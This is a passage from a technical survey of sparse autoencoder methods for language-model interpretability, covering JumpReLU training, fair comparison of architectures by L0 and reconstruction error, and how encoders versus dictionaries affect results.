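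If latent 2 has a threshold of 0.7, with λ = 1 and ε = 0.4, the window runs from 0.5 to 0.9 and contains only the false positive of 0.8 on token A. The reconstruction includes 0.8 of a direction that is absent from the activation, so $d_2\cdot(x-\hat{x})$ is −0.8 and $I_2$ is 2 × 0.7 × (−0.8) = −1.12. The estimated slope is (−1.12 − 1)/(2 × 0.4) = −2.65. Because the slope is negative, gradient descent raises the threshold. Above 0.8, the false positive is off and $I_2$ is zero, but the λ term still raises the threshold. Above 1.0, the score is outside the window and the threshold stops rising.

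A real feature moves the threshold in the opposite direction. If the threshold of latent 3 rises to 2.1, the latent stops firing on token B, where its correct score is 2.0. The reconstruction then lacks 2.0 of that direction, so $I_3$ is 2 × 2.1 × 2.0 = 8.4, and the estimated slope is (8.4 − 1)/0.8 = 9.25. Gradient descent therefore lowers the threshold until the latent fires again. Removing the score of 2.0 adds 4.0 to the squared error, not 8.4. The estimate is right only on average, because tokens that score just below the threshold contribute about 8 and those just above it contribute 0.

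Implementing this takes only a small change to the gradient calculation. The forward pass uses the true jump, while the backward pass replaces its derivative with a finite value inside the window and zero outside it. This is called a straight-through estimator. Rajamanoharan and colleagues proved that the ordinary gradient calculation then produces exactly the kernel estimate above. A narrow window makes the estimate noisy, and a wide one makes it biased. They used ε = 0.001 on activations with a mean squared length of 1, and other kernel shapes gave similar results.

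In this version, the L0 penalty trains only the thresholds, and all other weights are trained on the reconstruction error alone. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same approach for Qwen3 models.

### Getting a JumpReLU autoencoder to a chosen L0

λ is again an indirect control, even though the penalty now counts active latents. The blog post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that with the original method, L0 barely fell and a higher λ seemed to have no effect until about a billion tokens into training. Its author also never got the method to work on toy data. This is one practitioner's experience, and the choice of settings may explain part of it. *SynthSAEBench* used the original method on artificial data with a starting threshold and window width of 1.0, and found that it worked well with few dead latents.

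Researchers can also aim for a particular L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried replacing the penalty with

$$\lambda\left(\frac{\lVert f(x)\rVert_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}}-1\right)^2$$

and ended close to their targets on Gemma 2 9B, with a similar trade-off between sparsity and fidelity. As printed, the formula applies to each token separately, so it also penalises variation between tokens. *SynthSAEBench* keeps the ordinary penalties and adjusts λ automatically during training, for both JumpReLU and L1 autoencoders.

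Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) changed the training method more deeply. The straight-through gradient reaches all the weights instead of only the thresholds, λ rises from zero over the whole run, and a small extra penalty on inactive latents helps to prevent dead ones. The sparsity penalty becomes

$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M}\tanh\big(4\,f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert_2\big)$$

This function rises steeply from zero, then flattens near 1. For directions of length one, a latent's penalty is 0.997λ at a strength of 0.8 and almost exactly λ at 6.0. The total penalty is therefore close to λ times the number of active latents, but it still has a slope for weak latents and barely shrinks strong ones.

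According to the same blog post, L0 changes with λ under this method much as it does in an L1 autoencoder. The change is not always proportional, however. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of λ on artificial data with a true L0 of 11.

| Design | Setting that moves L0 | Is L0 exact or an average? | Does the number of active latents vary by token? | Are strengths shrunk? |
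|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | λ, indirectly | Average, measured after training | Yes | Yes |
| Gated | λ, indirectly | Average, measured after training | Yes | No, γ is about 1 |
| TopK | *k* | Exact on every token, if enough scores are positive | No | No |
| BatchTopK | *k* | Exact average in each training batch, approximate after conversion to a threshold | Yes | No |
| JumpReLU | λ, indirectly, or a target L0 in the loss | Average, close to the target if there is one | Yes | No with an L0 penalty, very little with tanh |

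## Putting different architectures on one plot fairly

A TopK autoencoder with *k* = 64 and an L1 autoencoder with λ = 5 control sparsity through different parameters, so researchers compare them by measuring L0 and reconstruction error after training. The comparison is informative only if the two were otherwise trained under the same conditions, and researchers can define "the same" in several ways.

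### The matching procedure

The researcher first holds constant the language model, the layer, the training text and the number of training tokens. Karvonen and colleagues trained every autoencoder on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in the data could not favour any architecture.

The next step is to train each design at several levels of sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues aimed for L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. TopK designs can be set to these values, but designs trained with a penalty may miss them. Very high values are of little use for ranking, because reconstruction becomes trivial as L0 approaches the number of entries in the activation. For example, principal component analysis, which Karvonen and colleagues also plotted, finds one direction per entry and reconstructs every activation perfectly, with an L0 about equal to the number of entries.

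Finally, the researcher measures the sparsity and reconstruction error of all the trained autoencoders on the same held-out text. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) does this with L0 and the standard FVU.

A fair plot places each autoencoder at its measured L0 rather than its training setting. In one comparison on GPT-2 and three Pythia models, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a measured L0 of 64 for TopK autoencoders, 63.0 to 63.7 for BatchTopK, and 58.4 to 60.1 for L1. Plotting all of them at 64 would overstate the L0 of the L1 autoencoders by 7–10% and make them look worse than they are.

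### Interpolating to the same L0

Measured L0 values rarely coincide, so a comparison at one L0 usually requires an estimate between two trained autoencoders. Gao and colleagues compared designs at an L0 of 128, which only TopK could reach exactly. For the others, they interpolated with straight lines between neighbouring points on a plot with two logarithmic axes. If the neighbours have L0 values $L_1$ and $L_2$ and errors $E_1$ and $E_2$, the estimated error at $L$ is

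$$E(L) = E_1\left(\frac{E_2}{E_1}\right)^{t} \qquad\qquad t = \frac{\ln(L/L_1)}{\ln(L_2/L_1)}$$

Suppose a baseline has an FVU of 0.30 at an L0 of 64 and 0.22 at 128, and a rival has 0.23 at 100. An L0 of 100 is 64% of the way from 64 to 128 on a logarithmic axis, so *t* = 0.64. The baseline's estimated FVU at that L0 is 0.30 × (0.22/0.30)^0.64, or about 0.246, so the rival's error is 6% lower.

A straight line on ordinary axes would put the baseline at 0.255 and the rival's lead at 10%. Error usually falls steeply at first and then flattens, so a straight line between two points runs above the curve and overstates the baseline's error. Interpolating on logarithmic axes largely corrects this, and is exact if error follows a power law in L0. A researcher can test the interpolation by predicting a measured point from its neighbours, such as the error at an L0 of 80 from the errors at 40 and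 160.

Interpolation only works between measured points. Gao and colleagues include ProLU-STE, an activation function similar to JumpReLU, in their plot at an L0 of 128, but they also report that all their ProLU-STE autoencoders had an L0 below 25. If both are right, the ProLU-STE errors at 128 are extrapolations, which are much less reliable than interpolations.

### Why one gap can sound small or large

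The rival's lead can also be measured horizontally, by comparing L0 at the same FVU. The baseline would reach an FVU of 0.23 at an L0 of about 116, so the rival needs 14% fewer active latents for the same error. The lead is 6% when measured by FVU at the same L0.

The two figures differ because L0 has to change a lot to change the error a little. Near the points of interest, the baseline's error is roughly proportional to $L_0^{-b}$, where *b* is the steepness of the curve on logarithmic axes. The two gaps are then related by

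$$\frac{E_{\text{rival}}}{E_{\text{baseline}}} = \left(\frac{L_{0,\text{rival}}}{L_{0,\text{baseline}}}\right)^{b}$$

The left side compares errors at equal L0, and the right side compares L0 at equal error. In the example, *b* is 0.45, so 0.86 on the right becomes 0.94 on the left.

On a flatter curve, the same percentage reduction in error corresponds to a larger reduction in active latents. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to the errors of their GPT-4 autoencoders implies that, with 131,072 latents, raising L0 from 64 to 128 lowers the error by only about 10%, which makes *b* about 0.16. On that curve, a method with 6% lower error at the same L0 would need about a third fewer active latents to match the original error. An improvement reported as 10% less error could also be reported as half as many active latents.

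The percentage improvement also depends on the choice of vertical axis. Lowering the FVU from 0.246 to 0.23 raises the variance explained from 0.754 to 0.770, an increase of only 2%. Readers can work out all of these percentages if a paper gives the two curves' actual values.

### Equal width, equal parameters or equal compute

Researchers usually give different architectures the same width, because a wider dictionary can generally reach a lower error at the same L0. But two autoencoders of equal width can still differ in parameter count and training compute.

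Gated autoencoders take about 50% more compute per training step than L1 autoencoders of the same width, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the L1 baseline 50% more latents in their main comparison. The gated autoencoders had 131,072 latents and the baselines had about 197,000.

The adjustment made the test harder for the new design, which still performed better. Its lead was larger in a separate comparison at equal width on a small one-layer model. The adjustment may even have favored the baseline too much, because much of the real training time is spent producing or loading the activations, which takes equally long for both designs.

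An appendix to the paper swaps the two widths, which would mean the gated autoencoders had the extra latents. This is probably a mistake, since the baseline has them in both the main text and the plot labels.

Dictionaries of equal width can also differ greatly in parameter count. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) compares several designs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M. A standard autoencoder has 25 million parameters, while Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA), which uses an attention module to predict part of each activation from earlier tokens, has 1,086 million.

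The right quantity to hold equal depends on the claim. Equal width suits a claim about dictionaries of a given size, since width is the number of latents that people may have to interpret. Equal compute suits a claim about the best dictionary for a given compute budget. Giving the baseline extra latents, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues did, works well when the new design still wins. If it had lost, the result would have been ambiguous, because the extra latents might have been the reason.

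A small token budget can also make a comparison unfair, because a design that learns quickly may lead one that would match or overtake it with more training. *Aligned Training* tests a method that ties each latent's encoder and decoder directions together, mostly in runs of 50 million tokens. In a further experiment with 500 million tokens, the method still had better reconstruction than Karvonen and colleagues' autoencoders, which makes it less likely that its lead came only from faster learning.

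### Tuning and dead latents

The best learning rate can differ between designs, so using the same rate for all of them can leave some better tuned than others. The best rate also depends on width. Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate at which training converges is proportional to one over the square root of the width, so quadrupling the width halves it.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for their L1 baseline on the one-layer model, then used that rate for all their gated autoencoders. Because the rate was tuned for the baseline, tuning is unlikely to explain the gated autoencoders' lead on that model.

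Gao and colleagues searched separately for each design:

| | L1 | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rates | 4 | 3 |
| Sparsity coefficients | 5 | 5 |
| Intervals for restarting dead latents | 2 | Not varied |
| Passes over 6.4 billion tokens | 8 | 6 |

Trying more settings tends to lower the best error found even when the settings make no difference, because errors vary randomly between runs. If their standard deviation is *s*, the best of eight runs is on average about 1.4*s* below the mean, and the best of three about 0.8*s* below it. A full search over the settings in the table gives three gated runs and up to eight L1 runs for each sparsity coefficient, so any such effect slightly favoured the L1 baseline.

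Dictionaries of the same nominal width can have different numbers of working latents because some latents are dead. In *Aligned Training*, about 20% of the latents in standard L1 autoencoders of width 4,096 were dead, compared with almost none under the new method. The standard dictionaries therefore had about 3,300 working latents and the new ones nearly 4,100. Keeping latents alive is an advantage, but it doesn't show that the working latents are better. Training a standard autoencoder with about 5,100 latents, so that roughly 4,100 survive, would help test this. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, the baselines generally had no more dead latents than TopK, so dead latents can't explain TopK's lead.

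Treatments for dead latents can move a point along both axes. Rajamanoharan and colleagues periodically restarted latents that almost never fired and found that this raised both L0 and loss recovered. Two runs with the same λ but different restart schedules may therefore appear at different points on the plot.

### Seeds, noise and crossing curves

Two training runs with identical settings give different results if their random seeds differ, because the seed determines random choices such as the starting weights. To tell whether a gap in error between two designs is real, a researcher needs to know how much the error varies between seeds.

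Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested whether benchmark scores could distinguish similar Matryoshka autoencoders, in which the first part of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activation on its own. He trained four variants on Gemma 2 2B, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants better than chance, and four of those seven were the reconstruction scores. On several of the other scores, a different variant scored best with each seed. The error axis is therefore more reliable than most of the alternatives, at least in this experiment.

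Chanin also gives a rule for the smallest reliable difference between two single scores. If five repeated measurements have a standard deviation of *s*, the threshold at 95% confidence is

$$|\Delta|^{*} = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2}\; s \approx 3.93\, s$$

Here 2.78 is the critical value of the *t* distribution for five measurements, and the factor of √2 accounts for noise in both scores. Chanin used the rule for repeated evaluations of one autoencoder, but it also applies to repeated training runs. In the invented example, the gap in FVU is 0.016, so a comparison of single runs is reliable only if *s* is below about 0.004. If each design is trained with five seeds and the averages are compared, the threshold falls to about 1.46*s*, and the same gap is reliable if *s* is below about 0.011.

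Many recent papers report repeated runs or margins, though not always for every comparison:

| Source | Repeated runs or margins |
|---|---|
| *SynthSAEBench* | Five seeds at each L0 |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | Five seeds per setting in the comparison of TopK, BatchTopK and L1 |
| *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* | Five seeds |
| Chanin | Three seeds for each Matryoshka variant |
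| *Aligned Training* | Three seeds in a reconstruction comparison on Pythia-160M |
| Luo and colleagues | Margins of 0.01 to 0.02 on the variance explained |

The "over 200" autoencoders from Karvonen and colleagues cover two language models, three widths, seven designs and six target L0 values. That makes 252 combinations, so there can be only about one run of each.

Luo and colleagues' results show why margins matter. In their main table for Pythia-160M, BatchTopK explains 0.94 of the variance and their own design 0.93, each with a margin of 0.01. In a second table with the same evaluation protocol, the order reverses, with BatchTopK at 0.931 and their design at 0.933. These results therefore do not establish which design reconstructs better.

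A sweep over L0 can partly make up for a lack of seeds. If two designs were equally good and the noise in each run were independent, one or the other would lead at all six L0 values by chance only once in 32 comparisons. The sweep doesn't protect against a badly chosen learning rate, which could harm every run of one design. It also can't replace multiple seeds for HierarchicalTopK, which *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes as training one autoencoder for several levels of sparsity. All the points on its curve come from one run, so a lucky seed could improve the whole curve.

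Training with several seeds also helps show whether two curves really cross. *Aligned Training* combines its method with p-annealing, which gradually changes an L1 penalty into something closer to a count of active latents. The combination explained more variance than p-annealing alone at most levels of sparsity, but p-annealing alone recovered slightly more loss at the sparsest ones. If that small lead is real, the combination is not a Pareto improvement on loss recovered.

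If the curves cross or the gap between them closes, the result should include the range of L0 over which each design leads. Karvonen and colleagues found clear differences between designs at L0 values below 100, but most designs performed about equally well between 100 and 500. Someone who tested only the denser range could easily conclude that the design hardly matters.

### When L0 does not count everything the decoder uses

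In a standard autoencoder, L0 is both the number of latents that fire on a token and the number of strengths that the decoder uses to reconstruct it. In Luo and colleagues' Persistent SAE, these numbers are very different. Each latent keeps a running state, which fades over time and rises when the latent fires:

$$h_i^{(t)} = r_i\, h_i^{(t-1)} + (1-r_i)\, a_i^{(t)}$$

Here $a_i^{(t)}$ is the latent's new activation on token *t*, and $r_i$ is a learned number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the state fades. The decoder uses the state $h$ instead of the new activation. If $r_i$ is 0.5 and the latent fires once with an activation of 8, its state is 4 on that token, then 2, 1, 0.5 and so on. The latent adds to L0 only once but contributes to the reconstruction on many tokens.

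On average, about 22 latents fired per token, but the state had 476 non-zero entries on Pythia-160M and 560 on Gemma 2 2B. A point plotted at an L0 of 22 would leave out more than 95% of the numbers the decoder uses.

Luo and colleagues therefore retested the designs under a matched read budget. For each token, they kept only the 20 largest entries available to the decoder and set the rest to zero. The table gives their results as FVU:

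| Design | Pythia, all entries | Pythia, 20 entries | Gemma, all entries | Gemma, 20 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.271 | 0.283 |
| Matryoshka | 0.090 | 0.093 | 0.293 | 0.306 |
| Persistent SAE | 0.067 | 0.079 | 0.275 | 0.311 |
| TFA | 0.087 | 0.762 | 0.377 | 0.706 |

TFA depends on thousands of small entries, so the limit ruins its reconstructions. The Persistent SAE loses much less, which means most of its non-zero entries contribute little. With all entries available, it reconstructs about as well as BatchTopK, but with 20 entries its error is about 10% higher on both models. Luo and colleagues are therefore somewhat generous in concluding that it reconstructs as well as standard designs on the same budget.

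The test has its own bias, because the limit applies to each token separately. BatchTopK normally uses more than 20 latents on some tokens, and the limit removes the extra ones. None of the designs was trained with this limit, and a Persistent SAE trained with it might do better.

The right count to plot depends on what the reader wants to explain. The new activations show what the autoencoder detected on the current token, but explaining the whole reconstruction also requires the entries carried over from earlier tokens. The matched budget is therefore the fairer basis for a frontier plot.

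### Reducing a curve to one number

When a plot contains five or six similar curves, it can be hard to see which is best and by how much. The blog post *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance* proposes fitting a Hill curve, a formula from biology, to each one. It measures damage as the rise in the language model's loss divided by the rise when the mean activation replaces every activation. With *x* = 1/L0, the curve is

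$$\text{damage} = \frac{x^{h}}{K^{h} + x^{h}}$$

The damage approaches 0 when many latents are active and 1 when almost none are. *K* is the value of *x* at which the damage is one half, and *h* controls the shape of the curve. If *h* is fixed at 1, *K* alone describes the curve, and a larger *K* means a better autoencoder. The post argues that four autoencoders are enough to fit this one-parameter version.

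The post applies the formula to published results for gated and L1 autoencoders. On the residual stream, *K* is 1.04 for L1 and 6.28 for gated, and *h* is 1.01 for L1 and 0.816 for gated. Across three sites, the post reports that *K* is five to six times as high for gated autoencoders as for L1, and *h* is lower by a factor of about 1.3.

The sixfold increase in *K* on the residual stream greatly overstates the practical gain. On the fitted curves, damage at an L0 of 10 is 8.6% for L1 and 3.3% for gated, a factor of 2.6. At an L0 of 100, it is 0.91% and 0.52%, a factor of 1.8. *K* is misleading here because it describes a point far outside the useful range. A *K* of 6.28 means damage reaches one half at an L0 of 0.16, or about one active latent for every six tokens.

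The post's author also admits that some fits for MLP and attention outputs are hard to tell apart from straight lines or ordinary power laws. In the comments, other researchers preferred to plot error and L0 on logarithmic axes, which makes the curves easier to compare without assuming a formula.

Averaging the error over a range of L0 is simpler, but the result depends on where in that range each design's autoencoders fall. Suppose two designs lie on the same curve as the baseline in the invented example, extended as a power law. One has autoencoders at L0 values of 40, 80 and 160, and the other at 50, 100 and 200. Their average FVUs are 0.280 and 0.254, so the second seems almost 10% better only because its autoencoders are denser. For this reason, Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing designs by each design's own average over L0 values from 40 to 200.

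A sounder single number is the average percentage gap in reconstruction error between the two designs at the same L0 values, interpolated where necessary. This average still doesn't show where the curves cross. A method with 10% less error at low L0 and 10% more at high L0 would score about zero, even though it is clearly the better choice for someone who needs a sparse dictionary. A single number is useful for sorting a long list of variants, but the full curves should accompany it.

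### Checklist for a fair comparison

- Train all designs on the same activations, from the same model and layer, with the same number of tokens in the same order.
- Check that a longer training run does not change the ranking.
- Train each design at several levels of sparsity, including L0 values from 20 to 200.
- Measure L0 and error on the same held-out tokens, using the same formulas.
- Compare errors at equal L0, interpolate on logarithmic axes, and do not extrapolate.
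- Give the gap in both error and L0, with the values behind the percentages.
- State the width, number of parameters and training compute of each design, and which of them the comparison holds equal.
- Search equally hard for good settings for every design, and report the search.
- Report the share of dead latents.
- Use several seeds, at least at one L0, and show the spread.
- Count every non-zero number that the decoder uses, and add a matched read budget if this differs from L0.
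- Show the full curves, and say where they cross or come within the noise.

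## Telling a better dictionary from a better encoder

Even in a fair comparison, each point on the plot depends on both the directions in the dictionary and how well the encoder chooses among them and sets their strengths. A good dictionary with a poor encoder can produce the same point as a worse dictionary with a good encoder. Researchers can separate the two effects by keeping a dictionary fixed and changing the encoding method.

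### The sparse approximation problem

Suppose training is over and the directions $d_i$ are fixed. Leaving out the decoder's offset, the best reconstruction of an activation *x* with at most *k* latents uses the strengths $a_i$ that solve

$$\min_{a}\ \Big\lVert x-\sum_{i=1}^{M} a_i\, d_i\Big\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert a\rVert_0\le k,\quad a_i\ge 0$$

This is the sparse approximation problem, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe SAE encoders as a weak algorithm for it. If we know which latents to use, finding their best strengths is a routine least-squares calculation. Choosing the latents is harder. A dictionary of 16,384 latents contains about 10⁹⁹ sets of 32, and because the directions overlap, the value of adding a latent depends on which others are in the set. The problem is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, so researchers use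 approximate methods in practice.

### Matching pursuit on four directions

Matching pursuit chooses latents one at a time. It keeps track of a residual, the part of the activation that it has not yet explained, which at the start is the whole activation. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the steps:

1. Score each direction by its dot product with the residual.
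2. Pick the direction with the highest score, and use the score as its strength.
3. Subtract that direction times its strength from the residual.
4. Repeat until *k* steps are done.

Suppose *k* is 2 and a dictionary has $d_1=(1,0,0)$, $d_2=(0,1,0)$, $d_3=(0,0,1)$ and $d_4=(0.8,0.6,0)$. The activation is (8, 6, 5), which is 10 times $d_4$ plus 5 times $d_3$.

| Step | Residual | Scores of $d_1$ to $d_4$ | Pick |
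|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8, 6, 5) | 8, 6, 5, 10 | $d_4$ at 10 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 5) | 0, 0, 5, 0 | $d_3$ at 5 |
| End | (0, 0, 0) | | |

A TopK encoder that used the scores from step 1 would keep $d_4$ at 10 and $d_1$ at 8. The direction $d_1$ scores highly only because it overlaps with $d_4$, and the encoder does not recompute the scores to correct for this. Its reconstruction is (16, 6, 0), with a squared error of 89. Giving the same two latents their best strengths, 10 and 0, lowers the error to 25, but reaching zero requires different latents.

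Matching pursuit also makes mistakes, because it never removes a latent it has chosen. If the activation is (4, 4, 0), made from $d_1$ and $d_2$ at strength 4 each, it picks $d_4$ at strength 5.6 and then $d_2$ at 0.64, which leaves an error of 0.23. Orthogonal matching pursuit recalculates the strengths of all chosen latents after every pick. It ends with $d_4$ at 5 and $d_2$ at 1, which reconstructs the activation perfectly but from the wrong pair. Two different sets of *k* latents can match the same activation unless every set of 2*k* directions is linearly independent.

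### Correcting only the strengths

Two experiments from 2024 tested how much of a design's lead comes from better feature strengths alone. The L1 autoencoder suited these tests because its penalty makes the strengths too low.

As a control, Rajamanoharan and colleagues corrected the scale and offset of each latent in a frozen L1 autoencoder. On a small one-layer model, this closed only a small part of the gap to gated autoencoders of equal width. The correction left the directions unchanged, so most of the gated design's lead must have come from better directions in the encoder, the decoder or both. This control doesn't distinguish between those possibilities.

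The other was the test for shrinkage by Gao and colleagues, which allowed a freer correction by optimizing the active latents' strengths on each token separately. In the four-direction example, this is the step from 89 to 25. The refinement noticeably improved both reconstruction error and the language model's loss for ReLU and TopK autoencoders, but closed only part of the gap between them. The rest of the gap must come from which latents the encoder picked or from the dictionary.

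*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated this test. Refinement again helped TopK somewhat, though the average strength did not change. Evidently, an encoder can set strengths imprecisely without setting them too high or too low on average.

### Replacing the encoder

In a third experiment, Rajamanoharan and colleagues discarded the encoders and kept the dictionaries. They computed the strengths with gradient pursuit, a version of orthogonal matching pursuit that approximates the recalculation at each step and needs only matrix multiplication. They call this inference-time optimisation. Because the researcher chooses *k* when running the solver, a single dictionary gives a curve instead of one point.

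Dictionaries trained at an L0 of about 100 often did better than those trained at about 10, even when the solver could use only 10 latents. The best L1 dictionary, trained at an L0 of about 99, was comparable to the best gated one, trained at about 20. Gated dictionaries kept a small advantage at most sparsity levels, and the gated encoder came closer to the solver's results than the L1 encoder did.

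Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that the high L0 of the best L1 dictionary may be partly an artefact of the many weak activations in L1 autoencoders.

On an ordinary frontier plot, that L1 dictionary would look like a poor choice for anyone wanting 20 or 30 active latents, because its own encoder uses 99. With the solver, it is about as good as any other. A frontier of trained encoders therefore shows which autoencoder works best with its own encoder, but it is weak evidence about which one learned better directions. Much of the gated design's reported gain seems to come from its encoder. Someone who needs only the directions should also test dictionaries trained at a higher L0 than the one they plan to use.

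### The amortisation gap

An encoder does its searching during training and then reuses what it learned on every new token, which statisticians call amortised inference. The price is the amortisation gap. Measured in squared error, with the same dictionary and the same number of active latents, it is

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}_{\text{encoder}}\rVert_2^2 - \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}_{\text{best}}\rVert_2^2$$

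According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation. Nobody can compute the best reconstruction for a large dictionary, so researchers use a solver's result instead. The error of that result is at least as high as the true minimum, so using it can only understate the gap.

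O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that a standard encoder must have a gap if features outnumber dimensions and any two can occur together. Their core argument starts by assuming that the encoder recovers every strength exactly. When feature 1 is present alone, latent 1's score then equals that feature's strength. The score must stay the same when feature 2 is also present, so feature 2 adds nothing to it. The same holds for every pair, so each latent's score responds only to its own feature. That requires as many independent scores as there are features, but scores that are weighted sums of *n* entries can include at most *n* independent ones.

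In the four-direction example, an encoder could stop $d_4$ from triggering latent 1 by using the weights (1, −4/3, 0), which give $d_4$ a score of zero. But latent 1 then scores −1.33 on the activation made from $d_1$ and $d_2$ at 4 each, so it stays off even though its feature is present.

The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible combination. It doesn't establish how large the gap is on typical data, where an encoder may almost always be nearly right. It also doesn't cover encoders with several layers or repeated steps.

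O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three features active at a time. When both encoders used the true dictionary, the feature strengths from an encoder with a hidden layer correlated nearly 10% better with the true strengths than those from a standard encoder. Optimising the strengths separately for each input did better still.

They also trained three kinds of encoder, each with its own dictionary of 16,896 latents, on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. The iterative solver took 100 steps per batch.

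| Encoder | L0 | Normalised MSE | Dead latents | Median interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35.7 | 0.061 | 11% | About 0.6 |
| One hidden layer | 31.1 | 0.055 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative solver | 18.6, ignoring strengths below 0.00001 | 0.070 | 0% | About 0.6 |

The encoder with a hidden layer had 10% less error and 13% fewer active latents than the standard one. The solver was sparser but less accurate than either, so neither beat it on both measures. O'Neill and colleagues say they had not optimised the solver for this scale. Each encoder also shaped its own dictionary during training, so the table compares whole systems and can't show how much of the improvement comes from encoding.

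### When a new encoder changes the ranking

Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, shows how far the encoder can distort a comparison of dictionaries. An expander autoencoder saves storage by letting each direction use only a few entries of the activation, in a fixed random pattern. Mendoza-Smith compared expander dictionaries of 16,384 latents with ordinary, dense dictionaries that store the same number of values in far fewer latents. All used 64 active latents on layer 12 of Llama-3.2-1B or Qwen2.5-3B. The table shows the dense dictionary's lead in loss recovered, first with the trained encoders and then with orthogonal matching pursuit on the same frozen dictionaries:

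| Model | Entries per expander direction | Dense latents | Lead with trained encoders | Lead with the solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 30 | 240 | 0.060 | 0.007 |
| Qwen | 30 | 240 | 0.012 | −0.005 |
| Llama | 102 | 816 | 0.115 | 0.082 |
| Qwen | 102 | 816 | 0.026 | 0.019 |

In the smaller pair, the lead nearly disappears on Llama and reverses on Qwen. Mendoza-Smith concludes that most of the gap on large models comes from the encoder, but this holds only for the smaller pair. In the larger pair, over 70% of the lead remains after the swap, so the dense dictionaries there seem better for reconstruction.

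The solver may help the expander dictionaries more because picking 64 latents out of 16,384 leaves more room for error than picking 64 out of 240. The expander encoders were also at a disadvantage because they had to reuse the decoder's directions, while the dense encoders had their own weights.

On Pythia-70M, orthogonal matching pursuit reduced the expander autoencoders' relative error by 15–25% at every setting tested. That error is a ratio of lengths, so the squared error fell by roughly 28–44%. But the solver processed only about 13,000 tokens per second on one graphics card, compared with 1.8 million for the trained encoder. That is fast enough to rank finished dictionaries on a sample of text, but not to run them on billions of tokens.

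A dictionary can be wrong even if reconstruction improves after a swap. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, made the same kind of swap on artificial data, but measured how well the strengths matched those of the true features. Replacing the encoder with an iterative solver made no meaningful difference, because the learned directions were substantially wrong. With the true dictionary, the solver recovered the features almost perfectly, with an average correlation of at least 0.95 on data like the training data. They conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck. This is compatible with Mendoza-Smith's results, since a solver can use wrong directions more effectively and lower the reconstruction error without finding the true features.

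### Training with matching pursuit

A stronger solver can also serve as the encoder during training, which produces a different dictionary. Costa and colleagues built such an autoencoder, MP-SAE, in which each step of matching pursuit is a layer of the encoder. On images of handwritten digits, with 1,000 latents, it reconstructed better than four standard designs at every sparsity level tested. It used about half as many parameters because it has no separate encoder weights. At 10 active latents, its reconstruction kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the standard designs levelled off.

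MP-SAE's learned directions overlapped more than those of the standard designs, but the ones it selected for any single image overlapped less. Costa and colleagues argue that single-pass encoders lead training towards dictionaries of nearly perpendicular directions, because their scores are reliable only for such dictionaries. If so, the encoder limits which dictionaries training can find, and replacing it after training can't remove that limit.

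*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) extends the comparison to four vision models, with dictionaries 25 times as wide as the activations. MP-SAE explained more of the variance at comparable sparsity on all four. Its error never rises when it takes extra steps at test time, whereas TopK autoencoders can get worse when they use more latents than in training. The paper doesn't claim that MP-SAE is a better design in general, and notes that a greedy method may work poorly on some kinds of structure.

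### Can the model read what a solver finds?

Bricken and colleagues worried that a stronger search might find features the language model cannot use, which is a reason to prefer the weak encoder. An SAE encoder computes a weighted sum followed by a simple nonlinearity, much like one of the model's own layers, so it should find features that the model can also use. On this view, an accurate description of the model should keep some of the reconstruction error that a solver removes. In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues left this as an important open question for future work.

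Figures from Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest that the worry is partly justified, although their paper uses them to argue for solvers. Suppose a model has a million concepts, with 100 active at a time. Ignoring constant factors, a nonlinear method can recover the active concepts from about 920 dimensions, but a linear readout needs about 20,000. A typical layer has 4,096 dimensions, so it could contain features that a solver can recover but a single linear readout cannot. The model might still recover these features over several layers.

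O'Neill and colleagues think the restriction to simple encoders is too strict, because activations come from many rounds of computation. They cite their interpretability scores, in which the hidden-layer encoder did best and the iterative solver did no worse than the standard encoder. These scores are evidence against the idea that stronger encoders find meaningless features. But they don't resolve Bricken and colleagues' objection, because a person can understand a feature that the model never uses.

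The increases in loss recovered on Llama and Qwen are more relevant. Later layers predicted better from the solver's reconstructions, so the solver restored at least some information that the model uses. But loss recovered measures the effect of whole reconstructions, not individual latents. A direct test would remove latents that the solver activates and the encoder misses, one at a time, and check whether the model's predictions change as the latents' meanings suggest.

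## How far new activation functions have moved the frontier since 2023

Most of the progress from new activation functions came in 2024, when researchers replaced ReLU and its L1 penalty with designs that switch weak latents off. These designs needed at most half as many active latents for the same fidelity. Where results are precise enough to show a difference, later activation functions have changed the error by a few per cent at the L0 values people use.

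### Gated autoencoders (April 2024)

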